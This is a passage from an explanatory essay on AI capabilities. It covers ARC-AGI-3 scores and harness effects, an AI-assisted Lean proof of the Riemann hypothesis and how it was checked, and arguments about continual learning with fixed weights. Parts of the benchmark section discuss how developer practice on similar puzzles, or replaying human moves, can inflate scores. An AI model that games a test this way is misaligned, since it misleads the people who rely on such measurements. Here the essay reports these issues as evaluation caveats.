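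TNW also criticises many news reports for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. But the harness can't account for the whole improvement, because Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games when it had much the same features as the adapter.

The Standard harness seems the better way to compare models from different companies, but the adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, who remember their plans between key presses. The difference between the two scores suggests that Astra is rather poor at choosing what to write down, which might matter in a long job where it can rely only on its notes.

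A more elaborate harness can also raise a weaker model's score. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. ARC Prize has released software that gets 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves, so a perfect score means little unless it comes from games the engineers had not seen.

### What the earlier models could not see

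Even with good settings, the models may have had trouble with how the games were presented to them. A person sees shapes on a screen, while the model receives thousands of numbers and has to work out which of them make up an object.

To test how much this matters, *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games in short strings of text. People needed fewer steps than AI systems in the original games, but not in the text versions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) also argues that perception limits agents more than planning does. Its agent, SARBLOH, completed 143 of the 183 public levels in one run. On a typical completed level, it took 77% as many actions as people.

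ARC Prize had argued the opposite, that perception could not be the obstacle because Opus 4.6 did so well on one game with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model run code on the frames, which could have made up for poor perception. Neither side has settled the matter. Five text games are a small sample, some of the originals' logic is spatial and can't be translated into text, and ARC Prize does not accept scores on public games as evidence of progress. If perception was a large part of the problem, the models reasoned about unfamiliar rules better than their scores below 1% suggested.

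### Fewer moves than people, at a higher price

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. It now describes an almost binary pattern in which frontier models may fail to understand a game at all, but play about as efficiently as people once they understand it.

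By the benchmark's measure, Astra learned from less experience than the typical successful player. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models always need far more practice than people to learn something new. The measure favours the models in one respect, because it counts moves but not thought. A model can write pages of reasoning before making a move. People had a time limit and earned $5 for each game they finished, so they had a reason to hurry, and pressing a key was often the quickest way to find out what it did. But people can stop and think too, and players get new information about the game from their moves, so it makes sense to count them.

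Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. Some human attempts failed, so the human cost per finished game would be higher. But most of the fee pays for people's time, and ARC Prize calculates that the electricity needed to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

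Computing usually gets cheaper, so the price is weak evidence about what models will be able to do. A more serious problem is that the comparison leaves out experience gained before the test. Chollet's ratio includes everything relevant that a system has already learned, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's training was relevant to these games.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Developers can prepare a model for a test without seeing its questions. They can have a model invent new grid puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. Repeating this millions of times could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that a hidden test puzzle would no longer be very new.

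ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not the companies intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the benchmark does. This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles, but not how much of its score depended on them.

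The private games in version 3 deliberately differ from the public ones, whereas the hidden puzzles in earlier versions resembled the public ones. Unless the private games had leaked, Astra can't have completed dozens of them by recalling solutions. OpenAI could still have trained it on thousands of other invented games. OpenAI says that the two harness settings do not specifically target the benchmark, but that statement does not cover the training.

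Such practice would make Astra's success less impressive by Chollet's stricter standard, which counts only situations the developer has not prepared for, but it would not mean that Astra had succeeded by memorisation. A model that has practised on many games and can then work out the rules of an unfamiliar one has learned a general skill, as Lake and Baroni's network did when it practised on a constantly changing series of tasks. The important question is how far that skill extends.

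In its notes on one game with bars that grow and shrink, Astra invented a shorthand: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" meant changing the lengths of two coloured bars in that order. In another game it recorded a turn number, its position, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 was the first model it had seen turn these games into algebra.

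Astra's notes record rules and quantities specific to that game, so it probably wasn't only matching each screen to a familiar one. We can't tell from the notes whether it learned to make them from mathematics and programming or from practice at puzzle games. An outsider could learn more by commissioning games in a quite different format, perhaps with sounds or text, and comparing the drop in Astra's performance with the drop in people's.

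OpenAI offers one piece of evidence from outside the benchmark, a demonstration by the researcher Ethan Mollick in which Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's training data ended, which makes the evidence useful, but it is the sequel to a popular game that people have written a lot about.

### A world with fixed rules

The games are also easier to learn from than most of life. Their rules are deterministic, so a button that opens a door once will open it again in the same circumstances. Nothing changes while the player thinks, and the game clearly shows when a level is over. An office worker gets much less reliable feedback. A client may reject a report for reasons unrelated to its quality, or accept a bad one without reading it.

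This would explain why the same model did so well at the games but much worse in Epoch's trial of office tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the office tasks also require knowledge and taste that the games don't. But it is evidence against treating the ARC-AGI score as a measure of learning in general.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because the games test only a small part of what its definition of AGI requires. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, according to TNW, that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

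When ARC Prize launched version 3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI had arrived. This weakens the suspicion that it is moving the goalposts by releasing three versions and rejecting each as proof. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's view, given when the best models scored below 1%, that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize has kept to that view, calling Astra a step change. Low scores in such a series can still be evidence against a claim to AGI, but the series can't confirm one if every high score leads only to a harder test.

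### How Chollet's view changed

In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because excitement over language models had drawn attention away from other ideas. Afifi-Sabet (2026) republished the remark in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but it is a poor guide to Chollet's current views.

The 2026 paper on version 3, which names Chollet as the benchmark's designer, is much more favourable to language models that reason at length. It credits them with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve new problems that stored knowledge alone can't solve. It also says that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. Chollet has therefore given up the claim that models that reason at length can only retrieve and interpolate, though the paper still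 makes that claim about models that don't.

His remaining scepticism is narrower. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only when they already know a lot about it and a program can check their answers exactly, whereas people can reason well about things they know little about. Six months later Astra learned the private games from scratch. How much this weakens the thesis depends on how Astra was trained. If OpenAI had it practise on many similar games, the result fits the thesis, because those games would have provided both the knowledge and the exact feedback. If not, Astra reasoned well in a field it had not been prepared for, which is strong evidence against the thesis.

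The same paper predicts that machines able to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" are still well out of reach. The prediction has no date, and puzzles with fixed solutions can't test it. ARC Prize says it is working out how a future benchmark could measure open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

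## New results in research mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis

Unlike an ARC-AGI puzzle, whose designer knows the answer, an open problem in mathematics has no known solution, so a model that solves one can't simply have found the solution in its training data. Open problems are therefore a good test of LeCun's claim that language models retrieve answers rather than invent them. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Whether this refutes LeCun's claim depends on what counts as inventing, since a new proof may consist entirely of existing ideas.

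### Generalising in a new direction

Interpolation means estimating what lies between known examples, and extrapolation means estimating what lies past them in the same direction. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) adds hyperpolation, which means estimating what lies in a direction in which the examples don't vary.

One of his illustrations is a lamp that casts a patch of light on a wall. Suppose the wall is 1 metre from the lamp, and you measure the height of the patch's edge at a few places along the wall. You find that at x metres along, the height is

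f(x) = √(x² + 1)

All your measurements come from the wall, so they don't directly tell you where the light goes in the rest of the room. But you might notice that the 1 could be the square of the distance y between the lamp and the wall. That gives

f(x, y) = √(x² + y²)

which describes a cone of light filling the room. If you had measured at x = 0, 1 and 2, the three kinds of estimate would look like this:

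| Where you estimate the height | Kind of generalisation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| On the wall, at x = 1.5 | Interpolation | 1.80 m |
| On the wall, at x = 3 | Extrapolation | 3.16 m |
| Off the wall, at x = 3 and y = 4 | Hyperpolation | 5 m |

Infinitely many other surfaces would also fit the measurements. The cone is a good guess because it is simpler than the curve on the wall, with no unexplained 1 in its formula. Ord thinks the most creative work in science resembles this. Non-Euclidean geometry, for example, was not a mixture or continuation of existing geometries.

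In 2024 Ord thought AI systems were bad at hyperpolation, and he found it suggestive that language models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. That evidence is now out of date, though the distinction between hyperpolation and other kinds of generalisation may still be useful.

Ord's distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply strictly. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), which LeCun co-wrote, points out that when each example consists of many numbers, a new example almost never lies between the old ones. Suppose you have 1,000 examples, each made of 10,000 unrelated numbers. The chance that a new example falls within the old range on every number is about 2 in a billion, and even that would not be enough to count as interpolation. A model that recognises a new photograph of a cat is therefore extrapolating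 in the mathematical sense. For proofs, Ord's terms work better as a loose way to ask whether a proof contains new ideas or only combines existing ones in a new way.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. For x = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 78,627 primes, which is 129 more than the actual count of 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

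In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected these errors to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

where s can be a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. (The sum only works when the real part is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values.) The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many less obvious places. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave grows roughly like x to the power of the zero's real part.

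The Riemann hypothesis says that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The waves then grow about as fast as √x, which is the slowest growth possible, because the zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of 1/2. The error in the prime count must then stay below

√x × ln(x) / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. For a million, this limit is about 550, so the actual error of 129 is well within it.

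Hardly anyone doubted the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had proved it. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that people prize such problems because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In October he guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

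### The announcement and the checks

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note on his website. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of Claude. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that he worked on the problem with Claude from 6 October to 16 November.

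He published 17 million lines of code rather than a readable paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of such a proof follows from the axioms of logic and mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

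Even a perfect kernel can't verify that the theorem at the top of the file correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. A proof could also rest on an extra assumption hidden in the code, so people also had to check the statement and the assumptions.

On 21 November two organisations, the Lean FRO (which develops the language) and the Mathlib Initiative (which supports its main library of definitions and theorems), certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that their communities ran several independent checkers, two of them formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), all 175,187 modules of the library compiled without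 errors, and two comparison tools matched its five main theorems to the intended statements.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did a separate analysis. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* says an independent checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations in the code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published detailed logs of his own checks, which also found no errors.

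The original proof turned out to contain a great deal of unnecessary material. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and a more readable one of about 300,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that both prove the same results, and that Rubinstein finished checking the compact version a day later. So the 17 million lines say little about how hard the mathematics is. (Alpöge's note also mentioned a written draft of over 250,000 pages, which many newspapers repeated. He said on 23 November that he had been joking.)

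The five theorems include the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called this version "vastly more important" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge modelled the proof on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. On the 113-hour clock from the experiments on small networks, for example, an equation like y² = x³ + x + 1 has about 113 solutions. The simpler version of the hypothesis guarantees that the true number differs from 113 by at most 2√113, or about 21, which is a square-root limit like the one for primes.

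Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians show that a zero repeats by differentiating the polynomial. The method fails at this step for ordinary whole numbers, because there is no obvious way to differentiate them.

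Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for these repeats and used a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's note at length. Alpöge wrote that he had been combining two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and that he guided the work to the right setting for the full version. Then, he said, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

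He gave one of what he said were dozens of examples. To study the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, or 1,000 for the primes up to a million. It is less clear who thought of using a chain at all. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* attributes the idea to Alpöge, but he writes in his note only that the earlier ideas "led us" to it.

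This division of credit rests on Alpöge's own account. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and he made the announcement the day after the company's shares began trading, though he said a cynical reading of the timing would be wrong. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alpöge also had a personal reason to claim more of the credit, because he had said since his student days that he dreamed of solving this problem. More seriously, he admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

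An earlier result gives some idea of what Claude could do with less expert guidance. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to prove the hypothesis, had failed but had found a new result about the zeros. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* says that the result raised a known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. The resulting paper (Claude, 2026) lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument. It says that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and that Alpöge and another mathematician studied the result afterwards.

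Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Three months later Claude had a proof, with Alpöge choosing the direction. His guidance may explain the success, but Anthropic may also have improved the model in the meantime. Anthropic could test this by giving the October version of Claude the same problem without a specialist's guidance, because that version's training data can't contain the proof.

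### How far people understand the proof

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but didn't know what it was. They have since begun to understand it. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an explanation by Rubinstein that sets out the main argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, and a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large.

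For example, a whole number divisible by 2^20 is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so if you can show that it is smaller than a million, it must be zero. Divisibility here serves roughly the same purpose as repeated zeros in Stepanov's argument.

Two much longer explanations, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, are attempts to reconstruct the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language. AI systems did much of the writing, and nobody has yet reviewed either explanation in full. Tao appreciated the progress but said mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it so far, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

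The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules predate AI. They require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The delay therefore does not suggest that the institute doubts the proof.

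### OpenAI's results and the problems that models don't solve

In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the institute's prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI said its agents had found such a breakdown. According to Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu*, about 10,000 agents worked together for 88 hours, which is equivalent to one agent working nonstop for a century.

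In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. One of them proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement in which the real parts of the zeros stay at least some fixed distance below 1 but need not all equal 1/2.

Others have not checked all these results equally well:

| Result | Announced by | State of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, 20 November | Certified by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative |
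| Generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions | Alpöge, 20 November | Accepted by several automatic checkers |
| Extension to some other zeta functions | Axiom Math, 29 November | Relies on three assumed theorems that someone must still compare with the literature |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with an outside force | OpenAI, September | Reports disagree on whether it settles the prize problem |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, October | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI says the others could contain errors |

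Understanding AI treats the Navier–Stokes prize problem as solved and says that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. But Hindustan Times describes OpenAI's result as a "forced" version, in which an outside force pushes the fluid, and lists only the Poincaré conjecture, proved much earlier, as a solved prize problem. A Lean proof is not a guarantee either, as CzechCrunch reports that some of OpenAI's had problems of the kind that reviewers looked for in Alpöge's, such as non-standard assumptions. The quasi-Riemann result follows from the full hypothesis, so at least the statement itself is no longer in doubt.

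Lists of solved problems also leave out the failures. In a September 2026 run of FrontierMath Erdős, a test made up of open problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 out of 68 on a fixed budget. Solving even two open problems is remarkable, but the success rate was only 3%. This objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody picked it from a long list of attempts after the fact. As thezvi points out, people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

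### Whether Claude invented anything

This proof contradicts the simplest version of LeCun's claim, that language models can only retrieve answers, because there was no existing proof to retrieve. The closest thing was a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier but made it public only after Alpöge's announcement. The draft takes a different approach and still has gaps, so even a model that had somehow seen it could not have copied a working proof from it.

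The choice of Stepanov's method as a model was probably the most creative decision anyone has described so far, and it seems to have been Alpöge's. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him and Claude to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse, in a remark collected in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. But if Alpöge's account is even roughly right, Claude did more than routine calculation. Mathematicians had known the method for over 50 years without managing to adapt it to the primes, and Alpöge says he doesn't fully understand how Claude did so.

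Claude probably did more than try a huge number of things and let Lean reject the mistakes. Ord's discussion of evolution shows that such a process can produce something new. Mutations are random, yet over billions of years they led to eyes and wings, because the environment tested each small change. But Lean gives much less guidance than an environment does. It can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that the result will help prove the hypothesis. Suppose a proof needs the right five techniques out of 1,000. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose them, and 10,000 agents each testing one combination an hour would need about 94,000 years to try them all. A system that finds the right combination in six weeks must have a good sense of which ones are promising, even with an expert narrowing the choice.

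That sense presumably came from having read most of the mathematical literature. Claude can draw on more fields than any one person knows, which may explain how it connected ideas that specialists keep apart. Keating saw such connections in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he thought the ingredients of the Riemann proof were completely different. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how much uses existing techniques.

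Rubinstein's summary suggests a new connection between known areas, one of the two possibilities Tao had described. Elliptic curves and theta functions are old subjects, so a much weaker version of LeCun's claim remains possible, in which language models can combine existing ideas in very powerful ways but can't create new concepts. But combining old pieces into a new procedure is the kind of reasoning that Chollet thought language models lacked in 2024, and much of human mathematics consists of it. The small model in *OMEGA*, which barely learned to combine two methods it had practised separately, is evidently a poor guide to what the best models could do a year later.

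To show that Claude had hyperpolated, mathematicians would have to find something in the proof that isn't a combination of earlier ideas. One sign would be a new definition that they later use for other problems, as they did with negative numbers or non-Euclidean geometry. Axiom Math has taken a small step in that direction by extending the method to other zeta functions, but for much the same purpose.

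The proof provides little evidence about Claude's sample efficiency. Claude had been trained on far more mathematics than Alpöge had studied, and nobody has reported how much computing the six weeks of work took. Someone who defines AGI by efficient learning can accept that Claude invented part of the proof and still deny that it learns as people do.

### Fields without a proof checker

The proof also fits Chollet's more recent view that reasoning models can automate a field when they already know a lot about it and a program can check their answers exactly. Number theory meets both conditions, since it has an enormous literature and Lean can check proofs exactly. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest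 problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. This is compatible with the other two views, since a program can't definitively test a wedding plan.

Alpöge's project allows a small comparison between work that a program can check and work that it can't. Claude's code passed every check, but Alpöge called the machine-written explanation unreadable and would not publish it. An explanation is harder to mark than a proof, because the marker has to judge whether a reader would understand it. This contrast is what one would expect if models are much better at checkable work. But Alpöge spent six weeks looking for a proof and may have spent very little time on the explanation, and the later summaries are evidently more useful. If mathematicians come to learn the proof mainly from explanations written by AI systems, the contrast will look temporary.

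Many fields lie between these extremes, because their answers can be tested but only slowly or at great expense. Suppose a model's ideas for new drugs worked as often as Astra's attempts at the open problems, about 3% of the time. In mathematics, the other 97% waste some computing, but a checker can discard them in hours. A drug company would have to pay for years of laboratory work and trials to find out which ideas worked. It would benefit much more from a model that makes fewer, better guesses. A proof found with an automatic checker doesn't show whether the model can do that.

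## Whether a model with fixed weights can learn on the job

A new employee is usually much more useful after six months than in the first week. She has learned which clients dislike surprises and where the old files are, and she no longer makes the mistakes her manager pointed out. A language model's weights normally stay the same however long a company uses it, so anything it learns about the job has to come through the prompt. If that works well enough, developers could build AI employees without inventing a new way of learning. Otherwise, even a very capable model might not get better at a job with experience.

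### Prompt, notes and weights

Suppose a podcaster has a model edit his videos, and tells it to begin each clip with his question instead of the guest's answer. The correction can go in three places:

| Place | What happens on the next video | How the lesson can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The model rereads the correction as part of the same conversation | The session ends, or the harness shortens the conversation |
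| Notes | The harness has saved the correction in a file and adds it to the new prompt | The model never wrote it down, or the harness doesn't retrieve it |
| The weights | The model begins with the question without any reminder | Later training overwrites it |

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes continual learning, or lasting learning during use, with a formula that covers both notes and weights:

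(new weights, new notes) = U(old weights, old notes, experience)

Here U is whatever procedure turns experience into changes. When the weights are fixed, only the notes can change. (Test-time training does change the weights, but the systems that used it on the ARC-AGI puzzles discarded the changes after each puzzle.)

Notes suit some lessons better than others. "Begin with the question" fits on one line, but a sense of comic timing probably doesn't.

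### Patel's saxophone lesson

In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that language models lacked some basic abilities, most importantly continual learning. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays, and rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks. He thought a person might also start at 5 but would improve. In his view, people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

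He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils, sending each one away at her first mistake. The teacher writes instructions for the next pupil, who reads them, makes a different mistake and is replaced in turn. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

Patel found that models did learn within a session. After he rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one improved, but it lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

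He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI video editor could understand his channel after six months as well as a human editor would. In December he added that companies would probably release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

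The saxophone comparison slightly understates what models can do with written instructions. A beginner can't play from them because she lacks the skill to follow them, but a professional who joins a new band can do a lot with a page of notes about how the band likes its songs played. In work such as editing text, a language model is often closer to the professional, so Patel's argument is stronger for skills that pre-training didn't supply than for one employer's preferences.

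Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the program-search method for ARC-AGI, replied beneath the essay that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and a little reinforcement learning would probably fix models' failures on Patel's podcast tasks. He said companies just hadn't made this easy for customers. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and need more attempts to learn, but he considered both differences of degree. He also thought models usually fail at useful tasks for other reasons, such as getting confused halfway through a programming job.

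### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes, whose comparison with immigrants Patel borrowed, argued in March 2026 that there is a difference in kind. He began with programs that clearly learn continually, such as the deep Q-network, which learns Atari games by trial and error. It starts with random weights and can become an expert without ever watching one play, using one rule to choose its next move and another to change its weights after seeing the result.

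Now suppose you record a million steps of a Q-network learning the game Breakout, train a transformer to predict its next move, and then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes asked whether the transformer would go on improving as the Q-network would. He thought it wouldn't, for these reasons:

1. Training looks for the transformer weights that best predict the recorded moves. It doesn't copy the Q-network's rule for changing its own weights.
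2. With its weights frozen, the transformer could continue the learning only by simulating it. It would need a working copy of the Q-network in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading the prompt, and it would have to update that copy millions of times.
3. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would eventually find the Q-network's own learning rule, but nobody can build one. Training a real transformer finds only the closest match that a transformer can compute, and Byrnes thinks this won't be close enough to keep learning.

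The transformer might therefore copy the good play it saw, but it wouldn't keep finding better strategies over the next ten million moves. Byrnes thinks language models that imitate people have the same limit. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning that changed him, at least not in a way that would work for a field missing from its training data.

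Byrnes presented this as a narrow point. He did not conclude that language models are stupid or can't lead to superintelligence, and he took no position in the post on how much of a frontier model's ability comes from imitation. He allowed that future models might match what people can learn in a minute. He would count any system that keeps changing its weights during use as a real continual learner, but he doubts that language models could teach themselves useful new concepts by training on their own output.

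In the discussion that followed, he defended the broader claim that long prompts and notes can't replace changes to the weights, even in models trained by reinforcement learning. He proposed a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject into the prompt. He predicted that the model would fail at hard questions the textbooks don't answer. Understanding eigenvectors depends on understanding matrices and how to multiply them, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers for building one new idea on another before it produces its next token. The small networks that couldn't work out the home town of Ann's boss had a similar problem.

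### What his readers replied

Several readers pointed out that a model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass through its layers. It can write down an intermediate conclusion and start from there on the next pass, as reasoning models do. Byrnes answered that the model's own writing would be like extra pages of the textbook, and just as unintelligible to it as the rest. That seems too strong, because once a model has written "Ann's boss is Bob", it no longer has to work out who Ann's boss is. It's harder to say whether this would work for dozens of unfamiliar concepts that depend on each other. One reader suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations it can easily use later.

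Later parts of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis rest on many intermediate results that weren't in the training data, so Claude must have been able to build on new results in its prompt, unless Anthropic retrained it during those six weeks. But the concepts in the proof seem to be mostly old, and Byrnes's prediction is about new concepts.

Another reader tested imitation on a much simpler learner, a strategy for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. He trained an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from step to step, to imitate the strategy over 50 choices, and reported that it kept learning successfully up to the 100th. This is a counterexample to the idea that imitation can never pass on a way of learning. However, the strategy only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, which is far easier to simulate than millions of changes to a large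 network.

Some readers doubted that most jobs require learning this deep. AI research, for example, already has well-developed concepts that models know from pre-training, and a video editor rarely needs a new branch of mathematics. If they are right, Byrnes's argument matters less for the economic definition of AGI, though it still matters a lot for AGI defined by learning ability and for any AI that is supposed to found new sciences.

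The remaining replies propose ways to change the weights, in case fixed weights aren't enough. A company could let its model work from prompts and notes for three or four months, then include the successful work in the next training run. In a comment on Patel's essay, someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, described a similar arrangement with extra training every week and eventually every day. Byrnes's argument doesn't rule out such retraining, since he considers only models whose weights stay fixed.

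### Why new training can erase old skills

Changing the weights creates a different problem. Imagine a tiny model that decides how many minutes a clip should last:

length = a × (1 if it is an interview) + b × (1 if it is for the website)

Suppose a and b are both 5, so the model correctly gives website interviews 10 minutes. The podcaster now wants 1-minute interview clips for social media, but the model gives them 5 minutes. If you train it only on the new clips, b has no effect on the answer, so training changes only a, which falls to 1. The social media clips are now the right length, but website interviews have dropped to 6 minutes.

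Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they described it in neural networks as early as 1989. The model could have fit both the old and the new examples, since a = 1 and b = 9 gives the right length every time. Training on the new examples alone could not find that solution, but training on a mix that includes some of the old website clips will. This method, called replay, is the simplest remedy, though someone has to keep suitable old data and pay to train on it again.

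Other methods try to limit the damage or make better use of new experience:

- A developer can penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or leave the main weights alone and train a small additional set. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI described a second network that produces such a set directly from a document.
- In SEAL (2025), the model writes its own training examples from new material and then trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing examples that improve its later answers.
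- Google's nested learning (2025) lets different parts of a network change at different speeds, so that some parts absorb recent events while others preserve older knowledge.
- In self-distillation (2026), the model first answers with a demonstration in its prompt, then trains to give similar answers without it. The podcaster's correction could move from the prompt into the weights in this way.

Developers can also train a model to use notes before deployment. One proposal is to have the model finish a task, write notes and use them in a second task, and then reward it for its success on both. The model would learn during training what is worth writing down, and could apply that skill in a new firm with its weights fixed. Many businesses would not let a developer train a shared model on their internal documents, but they could keep the notes private.

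It is hard to say how close weight-changing methods are to producing a system that improves over six months as an employee would. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning Bench* that researchers usually measure how well these methods insert given facts or raise accuracy on a given new task. Success on those measures doesn't show that a system would find out for itself what a job requires. The benchmark has been used to test only systems with fixed weights, so its results don't show whether weight-changing methods can do this.

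### How much fixed-weight agents learn

To measure learning separately from ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The measure is

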